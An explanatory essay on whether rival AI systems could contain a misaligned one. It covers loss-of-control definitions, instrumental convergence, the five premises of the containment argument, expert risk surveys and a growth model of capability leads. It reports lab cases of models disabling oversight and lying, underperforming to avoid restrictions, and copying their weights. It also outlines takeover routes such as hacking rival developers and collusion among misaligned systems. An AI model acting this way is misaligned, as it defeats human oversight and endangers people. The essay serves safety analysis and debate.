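# Whether competition among many AI systems can contain one that treats humans as expendable

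## What loss of control means, and what it is to treat people as expendable

Containment by rivals is the claim that if one advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system turned against people, competing systems would detect, resist and defeat it. It is part of a wider debate about whether people can stay in charge of machines that match or exceed them at most kinds of work. Much of that debate concerns how to make a single system safe. People who count on rivals accept that some systems may go wrong, but they expect that there will be many systems and that the safe ones will stop the others.

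Suppose a company uses a very capable AI system to expand its computing capacity, and the system could get far more electricity if the homes and hospitals on the same grid had none. Four other companies run systems of about the same strength. An engineer worries about this, and a colleague answers that the other four systems would never let it happen. The colleague may be right, but is assuming a lot about those systems, including that at least one of them would count a patient's death as a loss. The colleague also hasn't explained what it would mean for people to lose control here, or why a system that has no ill will toward anyone would cut off a hospital's power.

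### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. More than 100 experts guided the work under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, so this is about as close to an agreed definition as the field has. Because the definition requires that systems be outside anyone's control, a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is still under control, however it treats everybody else. The definition also applies to any number of systems, so it would cover five systems locked in a fight that no human could stop, as well as one system that had already won.

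Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such an outcome. First, the system must be capable of planning and acting over long periods, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring and perhaps copying itself to new machines. Second, it must have a propensity to use those capabilities against human control. Third, people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. In the electricity case, the company has supplied that opportunity. A customer-service chatbot with the same capabilities and propensity would have much less opportunity.

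A system's propensity to undermine control could come from a person who instructs it to do so, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. The more common worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Sometimes this happens because the system is trained on a goal that only approximates the intended one. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Sometimes the goal is correct, but the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure is due to a lack of skill, and early evidence suggests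 that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. The early signs came from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would trigger restrictions. Experimenters presented one model with what they said were its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it copied them to a new server. But agents could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of what they were doing in long tasks. In coding, they could reliably finish some jobs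 that would take a programmer about half an hour.

The part of that judgement about ability has become outdated fastest. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher writing about an event in October 2026 recalls that academics used to be the cautious ones, because earlier generations had promised too much and damaged their reputations. The researcher now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that colleagues would confidently say AI won't be able to do soon. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with a future founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. He sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano's remark is a judgement rather than a measurement, and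 the academic's point is about what systems can do, not what they would do. Bengio and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to say whether the tendencies of today's systems would carry over to stronger ones.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the active undermining of control described so far from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. On the electricity grid, an AI might actively seize control in one night. In the passive version, the utility, the regulator and the hospital each hand over a few more decisions every year, always for good reasons, until nobody is left who could run the grid by hand. Some writers call this gradual disempowerment. It is hard for rival systems to contain because there is no attacker for them to fight.

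### What people have when they are in control

Most writers on AI loss of control explain how people might lose control without explaining what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, July 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who plays the lottery fairly doesn't control whether they win, because they can't win reliably.

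On their account, whoever is in control needs four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics;
- sub-goals that pull in the same direction as the main goal.

A power company whose sensors work perfectly can still lose control of its grid if it has too few engineers to respond to what the sensors show.

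Control in this sense comes in degrees. Chin and colleagues distinguish control by individuals, by coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and by humanity as a whole. A person or group can lose control of something small while keeping control of what matters more. Their most useful result here is that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They give the example of courts so overwhelmed by fake evidence generated with AI that judges can no longer do their work, even though no AI has taken control of the courts.

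This is a very wide definition. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. The narrower definition is better for judging the risk of extinction, but the wide one covers a possibility that the colleague in the electricity case missed, which is that the rival systems could win without leaving people in charge. If the four rivals could stop the fifth only by wrecking the grid, the hospital would still lose power even though the dangerous system was beaten.

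### Why a system without malice might remove people

A system treats humans as expendable if it gives human life no weight in itself and keeps people only while they are useful to it or hard to remove. It doesn't have to hate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an artificial mind need not care about anything people care about. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. His orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is in principle compatible with almost any final goal. This establishes that a highly intelligent system could have such a goal, but not that the goal would give it a reason to hurt anybody.

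The reason lies in what many different goals have in common, and *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains it at length. MIRI has studied AI alignment for two decades and has become very pessimistic about it. *The Problem* starts with a minimal definition, under which a system is goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. A system can do this without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, takes its opponent's bishop because doing so helps it win.

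A system like that, acting in the real world, will do better at nearly any goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gathers resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence because systems with different final goals converge on the same means. People can get in the way by shutting the system down, retraining it or building a second powerful system with different goals. They also use land, energy and food that it could use for other purposes. MIRI's researchers conclude that if a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses humans at everything) did not care about people, it would remove them or make the Earth unliveable as a by-product of what it built. *Instrumental Convergence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the site If Anyone Builds It, describes the issue as "not malice, but indifference."

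In MIRI's account, one reason for an AI to get rid of humans is that they can create rivals to it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI does not set the deadline for dealing with this problem, which might push a young AI into acting before it is ready. The prospect of competition may therefore deter a dangerous system, but it may also make the system act sooner.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio makes a similar argument but reaches a more modest conclusion. MIRI's researchers expect extinction by default, while Bengio claims only that a rogue system could be built and that this could happen in several ways. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a computer is possible. A computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself to many machines and pool what the copies learned. If it also pursued its own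 goals, and those goals did not strictly include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm wherever people competed with it or became "a resource or obstacle". In his example, an AI told to fix the climate designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because humans are the main obstacle and nobody had told it clearly enough what counts as harm. Bengio grants that such harm need not follow, but he answers that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, and that a large difference in power can turn a slight misalignment into a serious one.

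MIRI's researchers argue that being useful stops protecting people once a stronger party gains more from overpowering them than from trading with them. People did not go on trading with horses, for example, after the automobile came. The economic principle of comparative advantage implies only that a party who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, not that trade is its best option.

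The remaining factor is how hard it would be to remove people, which rivals could affect. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* claims that most goals that place no value on human welfare will favour killing everyone if there is a "sufficiently cheap and reliable way" to do it. Four watchful rivals could make an attempt harder and less likely to succeed, and a system that cared nothing for people might then leave them alone for as long as that lasted. The colleague in the electricity case is best understood as arguing that rivals would have this effect. That could be true, but the people on the grid would still be expendable, and their safety would depend on the rivals continuing to deter an attempt.

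### Whether capable systems must have open-ended goals

This reasoning assumes that the dangerous system has a goal without limit. A system whose task is to balance a power grid until Tuesday has no obvious use for the rest of the planet's resources. The argument is much weaker if developers can build very capable systems with bounded goals like this, or with no goals at all. Bengio himself thinks that AI systems might be safe if they are not agents, meaning that they answer questions without pursuing aims in the world. Some researchers are now trying to separate predictive ability from agency.

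Sharadin raises a philosophical version of the objection. He observes that Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that certain means "promote" almost any goal, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. He examines two accounts from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that both weaken the case for dangerous convergence. Energy can be useful for nearly every goal even if seizing the energy supply is not a good move for a particular system with a particular goal at a particular time.

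MIRI's researchers argue that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as being goal-oriented, because a system that drops its aim at the first obstacle will not finish anything difficult. Customers will pay for persistence, and the leading companies are openly trying to build it. This seems right, but a system can persist at a task without having a goal that can never be fully satisfied. Stockfish, their own example, pursues a win relentlessly and stops when the game is over, though it has no representation of anything beyond the board and so can't settle the matter for a system that does. Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that is harder to dismiss. They expect a real system to come out of training with a great many strange preferences, perhaps thousands or millions. If even one of those could never be fully satisfied, the pressure to acquire more resources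 would remain, however modest the others were.

Critics who share much of MIRI's worry have objected to its confidence. In the discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one complained that the essay relies on a very sudden jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI. This critic thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if there were three years of roughly human-level systems in between.

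The objections make it less certain that any given system will treat people as expendable, but they don't show that none will. Bengio points out that someone could build such a system on purpose once the method is known. That is enough to raise the problem for containment by rivals, since the argument starts from a world in which one such system exists. The objections also help the optimist a little, because if boundless goals are rare, a rival is less likely to have them.

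### Counting systems

The five systems in the electricity case were easy to count because there were five companies, but counting systems in practice takes more care. A model is the product of training, and an instance is one running copy of it. Thousands of instances can share the same weights and dispositions, so ten thousand copies of one model are not ten thousand independent safeguards. Here, a rival system means one of comparable ability with a different developer, owner or goal.

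A world is unipolar if one system or actor holds decisive power, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. The number of AI instances doesn't determine which it is. A world with many agents could be unipolar if they all run on one model, while two models of comparable power would make it multipolar. The colleague's answer assumes a multipolar world, so it doesn't address the view that a single system will gain decisive power.

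The literature on loss of control has often treated the number of AI systems as a detail. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of MIRI's view compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city, where lessons learned from a harmless baby dragon have to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down. The defender thought the same problem would remain with a hundred dragons, each with an owner who believed it was theirs, because people would still have to infer how grown dragons behave from watching small ones. The critic chose to discuss a single dragon because the complications of having several didn't affect the point. Both may have been right about that point, which was whether safety measures that work on weak systems keep working on strong ones. Whether the dragons would fight each other, and what would be left of the city, are separate questions.

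### How likely experts think it is

Some people find loss of control implausible, while others expect it. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Those who find loss of control implausible argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. By contrast, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

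*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites the standard survey, from 2023, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. When the organisers of an event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience beforehand, the median was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because people who come to such an event are already worried. Critics have argued that the 2023 survey itself overstates the risk, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* faults the way it frames the question.

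*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the personal estimates of extinction risk that people in the AI industry gave in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. It doesn't make sense to average these figures, because they have different time frames and conditions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts from a worked example that shows how much the conditions matter. In it, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at 40% if developers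 have to make a documented case that their systems are safe.

Surveys about smaller disasters produce higher probabilities, which are easy to misread as forecasts of extinction. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe might mean over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With pragmatic precautions, five of the 24 still had more than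 a 10% chance. Harm on either scale could come from loss of control or from a criminal using AI.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the same question that AI researchers were asked in 2023. The median was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The answers add little as a forecast, because the models were presumably trained on much the same human arguments. Their similarity is more important, because it may mean that systems from different companies would not be independent checks on one another.

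## The case that rival systems would contain a dangerous one

Several distinguished people agree with the colleague who trusted four other companies' systems to protect the hospital. In January 2024, TIME asked Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI. He answered that "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, just as police and armies deal with dangerous people. LeCun won the Turing Award for work behind modern computer vision and, according to Brown University (2026), is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. The science-fiction writer David Brin, the AI researcher Beren Millidge, and Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have developed the idea in more detail.

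They disagree about how much work containment would take. LeCun expects good systems to stay ahead by default. Brin thinks people would have to set up the competition deliberately, with rules and rewards. Buterin trusts defences more than any AI's good intentions. Millidge, whose January 2026 essay states the argument most carefully, isn't sure that many rival systems would be better than one.

### Why many systems might be safer than one

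In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin complains that almost everyone pictures AI as the slave of a corporation, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single overlord like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. AI systems can't be rivals in any of these pictures, so no system of comparable ability can object when one misbehaves. Brin would instead give the most powerful systems separate identities and reward them for exposing each other's faults, perhaps with memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world. A system that became smarter and behaved benevolently could reproduce, if necessary by splitting into smaller systems to keep the competition fair.

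Competition is attractive because people wouldn't have to be clever enough to check a superhuman system themselves. Someone who can't audit a brilliant accountant can hire a second one and pay for every error the second one finds. That works as long as the two are separate people who don't collude, which is harder to guarantee with software. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, points out that AI systems can copy, split and merge at will, and that a "single" agent today is often several instances running on different models. If nobody can tell which AI did something, nobody can punish it or give it a bad reputation. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin wants every agent to carry a unique digital licence for this reason. He admits in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI systems may easily divide into separate units but struggle to keep those units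 sincerely competing.

LeCun's optimism has more to do with how technology develops. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that superhuman AI will not arrive as a single event. Developers in many places will build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot and add guardrails as the systems improve. Some will succeed, and their systems can deal with the others, in his words, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He also thinks breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a big lead. Other groups reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months without detailed information about it, and engineers carry ideas with them when they change jobs.

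LeCun said in the same interview that human-level AI was at least a decade away, a forecast that now looks much too slow. His argument can still hold, because it depends on progress being gradual and widely shared rather than slow, although faster progress gives rivals less time to respond. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people can recover from a failure, and evidence could in principle settle both questions.

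Millidge argues that the main advantage of having many systems is that people get more than one try at alignment. If the first powerful system ends up controlling everything, its alignment has to work the first time, and people have solved almost no hard problems that way. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had been required to write down a method for aligning GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. In practice, a few years of trial and error on earlier models produced techniques that worked fairly well. With many systems of similar strength, a first one that turns out badly is soon out of date, and later developers can learn from it.

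A second try is possible only if people survive the first failure. Millidge thinks they can under two conditions. First, the offence-defence balance (how much effort an attack takes compared with the effort needed to stop it) must not strongly favour attackers. Second, the aligned share, meaning the fraction of total AI power held by systems that value human life for its own sake, must be high enough, though he doesn't put a number on it.

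### What a rival could do about it

A rival could detect what the dangerous system is doing, expose it, deny it resources, or fight back. LeCun expects detection to work like a spam filter. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people will deal with the digital world through personal AI assistants, so a foreign government's persuasive AI would have to get past an assistant at least as smart as itself to reach a voter. On the electricity grid, a rival working for the hospital might spot a strange pattern of switching requests. These defenses work only if somebody has built the filter before the attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to this kind of optimism, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis that another AI had induced.

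In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, Brin (2026) describes a small, real example of one AI system exposing another's faults. A reader had OpenAI's ChatGPT review Brin's book *Ailien Minds*, then asked Anthropic's Claude to criticise the review. Claude found that ChatGPT had missed the book's central proposal, separate identities for AI systems, and had filled the space with general remarks about AI. Brin thought this was accurate. But Claude had already read Brin's own angry notes on the review, so a person had found some of the faults first. ChatGPT also had no reason to hide anything, so the example doesn't show that one system could catch another that was trying to conceal a plan.

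To deny resources, the grid operator's system could refuse to reroute the power, or a cloud company's system could refuse to rent out more computers. Buterin applies the same thinking to the targets of an attack. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) addresses *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In Buterin's summary, superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads by 2030 to either utopia or total annihilation. In the bad ending, the AI kills people with a bioweapon. According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Buterin wants defences that "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down every wolf. If the strongest AI could cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, Buterin reasons, the second-strongest could fit ordinary buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

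Kokotajlo accepts that armour is better when it is available, but says societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everybody body armour isn't practical. His more damaging reply is that the dangerous system, which in his scenario belongs to the leading company, would design most of the defences, including the filters. It could run impressive-looking safety projects while leaving out the few that would stop it. So Buterin's plan needs a second system with its own engineers and factories.

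Rival systems might fight back by breaking into the dangerous system's computers, corrupting its code or deleting its copies. A rival with allies wouldn't have to be the strongest system to do this. Suppose the dangerous system holds 30% of all AI power and each of four rivals holds 17.5%. It can beat any one of them, but together they hold 70%. Millidge expects coalitions like this to form against whichever system is strongest, as they do among players of strategy games such as *Civilization*. Adding up the rivals' shares is only a rough guide, since systems that cannot trust each other may not be able to combine their strength.

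### The human institutions behind the idea

Brin insists that none of this is new. In a January 2026 statement, he calls competition between lawyers, businesses or scientists the only method that ever tamed human predators (Brin, 2026). According to a page from the Foresight Institute, a research organisation, the roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to AI before Brin did, in the book *Mind Children*.

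In each of the human examples, something besides the competitors helped. Two lawyers will find flaws in each other's cases because their clients want opposite things, but a trial also needs a judge whom neither side controls. When a company sells a faulty product, a competitor can advertise the fault and win customers because they are free to leave and the law forbids the two firms to collude. Brin agrees with a reader who told him that "competitive games need rules and referees", and who worried about an arms race among AI systems without them. He also expects some systems to cheat.

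It is less clear who would referee. Human judges are about as clever as the lawyers in front of them, but people supervising advanced AI might be less clever than the systems they supervise. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin hopes that AI systems will choose to create a light-handed regulator for themselves. He argues that open competition has found more errors and created more wealth than any hierarchy, and that an AI ruling alone would stagnate. A system that wanted to keep discovering things might find this persuasive, but one that only wanted a hospital's electricity would have much less reason to accept a regulator.

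The comparison with police raises a similar problem. Millidge notes that societies contain a fair number of criminals and sociopaths and are still safe and cooperative. That is because most people are not criminals and the police can call on more force than any gang. When LeCun compared good AI to the police, TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said he considered guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. This doesn't answer the objection. He gives a better answer elsewhere in the interview, where he says open research would let society move so fast that "the bad guys always trail behind". But that answer requires the good systems to be stronger than the bad ones, so having good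 systems isn't enough.

The last model is the balance of power between states. Millidge thinks that from about the 17th century, the main obstacle to any one European country dominating the others was that the others joined forces against it. They did so because they could see who was gaining and none of them could safely fight alone. He warns that the effect is stronger in games, where players communicate instantly and care only about winning. The balance also protected the great powers better than it protected anyone else. Prussia, Austria and Russia kept the peace among themselves in the late 18th century partly by dividing up Poland.

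### The five premises

For rivals to contain a dangerous system and keep people safe, five things have to be true:

1. No system outruns the rest before they can respond.
2. Enough rivals have a motive to protect people.
3. Rivals do not come to terms with the dangerous system.
4. Rivals do not fail at the same time.
5. The contest leaves people safe and in charge.

The argument needs all of these conditions to hold. In the electricity grid example, the fifth system might improve so much in a week that the other four can't stop it. If they do keep up, they might see the hospital lose power and have no reason to care. They might care a little, but accept a share of the electricity in return for not intervening. Or they might be determined to help, but share a security flaw and all fail at once. Even if they defeat the fifth system, they could wreck the grid in the process or keep control of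 it afterwards.

An argument can be doubtful even if each of its five premises looks fairly safe. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The real premises aren't independent, and people could survive even if the argument failed, for example because no dangerous system ever appeared. But someone who wants to be 90% confident that rivals would contain a dangerous system needs to be very confident about every premise.

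LeCun accepts the first premise outright. Millidge leans only weakly towards it, because it depends on how quickly a leading system can improve itself compared with the size of its lead. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that it depends on whether AI progress is exponential or faster. If all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is twice as strong as its rival stays twice as strong. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens, and a sudden leap could let the first system to make it take over.

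The four proponents differ most on the second premise. LeCun told TIME that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals and nobody would buy one that wanted to dominate. Brin doesn't count on that, and would reward systems for behaving well. Buterin wants to depend on the premise as little as possible, and Bitcoinist quotes his advice to build technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". He can't avoid it entirely, since some AI still has to design the filters honestly. Kokotajlo raises a problem for the first two premises together. Making a system safe takes extra work, which he expects would set a company back by more than three months, so the rivals most likely to protect people may be the furthest behind.

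The third premise gets the least attention. LeCun's argument needs it, but he doesn't state it. Such omissions were common in the podcast interviews, where Koçak and colleagues found that about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Millidge comes close to denying the premise in a footnote. He suggests that AI systems in a stalemate could agree to divide the universe according to their relative power on Earth, and calls this "an obvious equilibrium solution". People would have little power by then, so they could not expect much from such an agreement. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden thought it likely that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate to overthrow humanity if no aligned one existed.

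Brin makes the fourth premise a requirement, asking for AI types diverse enough to check on each other, and LeCun expects diversity to follow from having many developers. One of Buterin's critics doubted that even thousands of companies would be enough, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), Wu expects similar training pressures to give different projects' systems similar abilities and behaviour, and counts this as a reason to think that no system will pull ahead. But this similarity would also make the systems more likely to share a flaw.

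Even the advocates are cautious about the fifth premise. Buterin concedes that his defences would leave people "far from a clean victory" and that a war fought with engineered diseases would still be extremely dangerous. Millidge worries that over a longer period, even without war, a system that spends some of its resources on helping people may lose ground to systems that spend nothing on them, because it has less to spend on its own growth. Brin hopes that rules will prevent this and wants people to remain among the competitors as far as they can. LeCun more or less takes it for granted that people will stay in charge.

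### What one dominant system would risk

A proponent can accept many of these doubts and still prefer rivals, because the alternative may be worse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes what some people expect from the first project to build superintelligence. Its AI takes over AI research, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The project then uses the AI to develop weapons such as huge drone swarms, or cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating. It now has a decisive strategic advantage, which means it can overpower everyone else combined, and it can stop every other AI programme by threat or force.

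If the project's leaders control their system, everyone else lives at their mercy, and AI surveillance could keep them in power indefinitely. If they don't control it, nothing is left that could stop the system. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he sees the concentration of power through proprietary AI as a bigger danger than anything else. Buterin objects to the common assumption that the only way forward is to build a single AI hegemon and make sure it is aligned. Kokotajlo agrees with him on this, though they disagree about much else. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson argued that Buterin's view offers more hope for a world where only one company solves alignment, which is a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

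A simple calculation illustrates Davidson's point and its limits. Suppose that any project has a 30% chance of producing an aligned system. With five independent projects, the chance of getting at least one aligned system that might protect people rises from 30% to 83%, but the chance of getting at least one misaligned system is 99.8%. Whether five projects are better than one depends on whether one or two aligned systems can hold off three or four misaligned ones.

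Wu concludes that people are better off with several AI systems than with one, whether all, some or none of them are kind. If all are kind, the others can correct one that misunderstands what people want and, say, keeps them happy with drugs. If only some are kind, people can side with those. If none are, one system might still stop another from exterminating humanity because it thinks its opponent would gain more from the extermination. But a system might also attack people because they were useful to its opponent. A bigger problem is that Wu defines competition as a situation in which no system can destroy or control another, which assumes the first premise. Wu also compares best cases with best cases and worst with worst, and so never considers whether competition makes the worst case more likely.

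There are other options besides relying on rivals or accepting a single dominant system. Kokotajlo wants countries to govern AI development together. Buterin himself wants more than competition, and his proposals in *d/acc* (2025) include legal liability and a way to pause industrial-scale computing hardware around the world. Millidge shows why a plan that relied on rivalry alone might be hard to carry out safely. Anyone who expects a single dominant system to be bad has a reason to race even without hope of winning, because a close second leaves the winner less time to take over. But a company that races has less time to make its own system safe, so the effort to keep rivals level could produce rivals that don't protect anyone.

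## Whether one system could outrun all the others

Rivals can't contain a dangerous system that has a decisive strategic advantage, however many there are and whatever they want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines this advantage as a lead large enough to take complete control of the world, so topping a benchmark or earning the most money isn't sufficient. The first premise of the argument for containment is that no system gets such a lead before the others can respond.

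Whether one system could outrun all the others depends on the leader's head start, how fast it can improve itself, and how quickly it can turn ability into power. Millidge estimates that training a new model takes three to six months. If the leader is three months ahead and needs four months to train a successor, a rival will reach the leader's current level before the successor is ready. Earlier writers expected a self-improving system to double its ability within hours or even seconds, partly because they assumed it would think at the speed of a computer chip. Today's models are millions of times slower than that. But a system that could learn new methods while running, or rewrite the software around its model without retraining, would improve faster than Millidge's estimate implies.

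Turning ability into power takes time as well. Among people, intelligence is only loosely correlated with political or military power. An AI with a lead of a few months couldn't wait for the next election, and Millidge doubts that it could earn enough in that time to outbid its competitors for staff and computers. He thinks the quickest route would be to break into the other developers' computers, where it could delete their systems or corrupt them too subtly for anyone to notice. In the electricity case, the fifth system might attack the other four companies before it interfered with the grid.

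### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose that the ability of AI systems doubles every T months, and that the leader is three months ahead. The leader is then 2^(3/T) times as capable as the follower. The same lead can be trivial or enormous, depending on T:

| Time for ability to double | Ratio with a three-month lead | Ratio with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
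| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

One common measure of AI ability is the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo put the doubling time of that length at four months and Lifland at four and a half, both down from five and a half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But the open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, so they were catching up.

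A system that can finish tasks 1.7 times as long is not necessarily 1.7 times as strong in a fight, but assuming it is gives a rough idea of how large a decisive lead would be. If four equal rivals could combine their strength perfectly, a leader would have to be more than four times as capable as each of them, or more than two doubling times ahead. That lead is more than eight months if ability doubles every four months, and more than two months if it doubles every month.

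All of this treats T as fixed. Self-improvement could make T shrink as systems become more capable. A simple way to describe this is to let ability, A, grow at a rate proportional to A to the power p:

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

Here k is the same constant for every system, and p measures how much a system's ability helps it become more able. For example, suppose a leader has an ability of 2 and a follower has an ability of 1, with time measured in units that make k equal 1.

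- If p is ½, the leader's advantage shrinks from 2 times to about 1.5 times after two units of time, and to 1.1 times after ten.
- If p is 1, both systems grow exponentially and the leader stays exactly twice as capable.
- If p is 2, the leader is three times as capable after a quarter of a unit, six times after 0.4 and about 51 times after 0.49. At half a unit, the formula gives it infinite ability.

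A system with capability A has a percentage growth rate of k·A^(p − 1). When p is below 1, the more capable system has the lower percentage growth rate, so the ratio between it and the follower shrinks. The more capable system has the higher percentage growth rate when p is above 1. Buterin's distinction between exponential and faster-than-exponential progress corresponds to p = 1 versus p above 1.

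No real system's ability can become infinite, and shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow the leader down first. But the leader would only need to get far enough ahead. Under the formula, the follower always reaches a given level the same length of time after the leader did, whatever p is. With p at 2, the follower reaches the leader's starting point just as the leader's ability becomes infinite in the formula. A steady three-month lag could therefore hide a gap in ability that is widening very fast.

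Millidge thinks p is probably below 1, though he doesn't hold the view strongly. Developers have to double training resources for each further fixed reduction in a model's error. Algorithms have also improved at a fairly steady pace while the field's money and staff grew rapidly, which suggests diminishing returns. Even if p is between 0 and 1, the follower may not be safe. The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's shrinks, but the difference keeps growing, and some economic models of conflict make the outcome depend on the difference.

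### How close the developers are

On public evidence, the leading companies are very close together. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon drew roughly level, and the two topped the index when Hong tested them for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Google was not far behind. By October its Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

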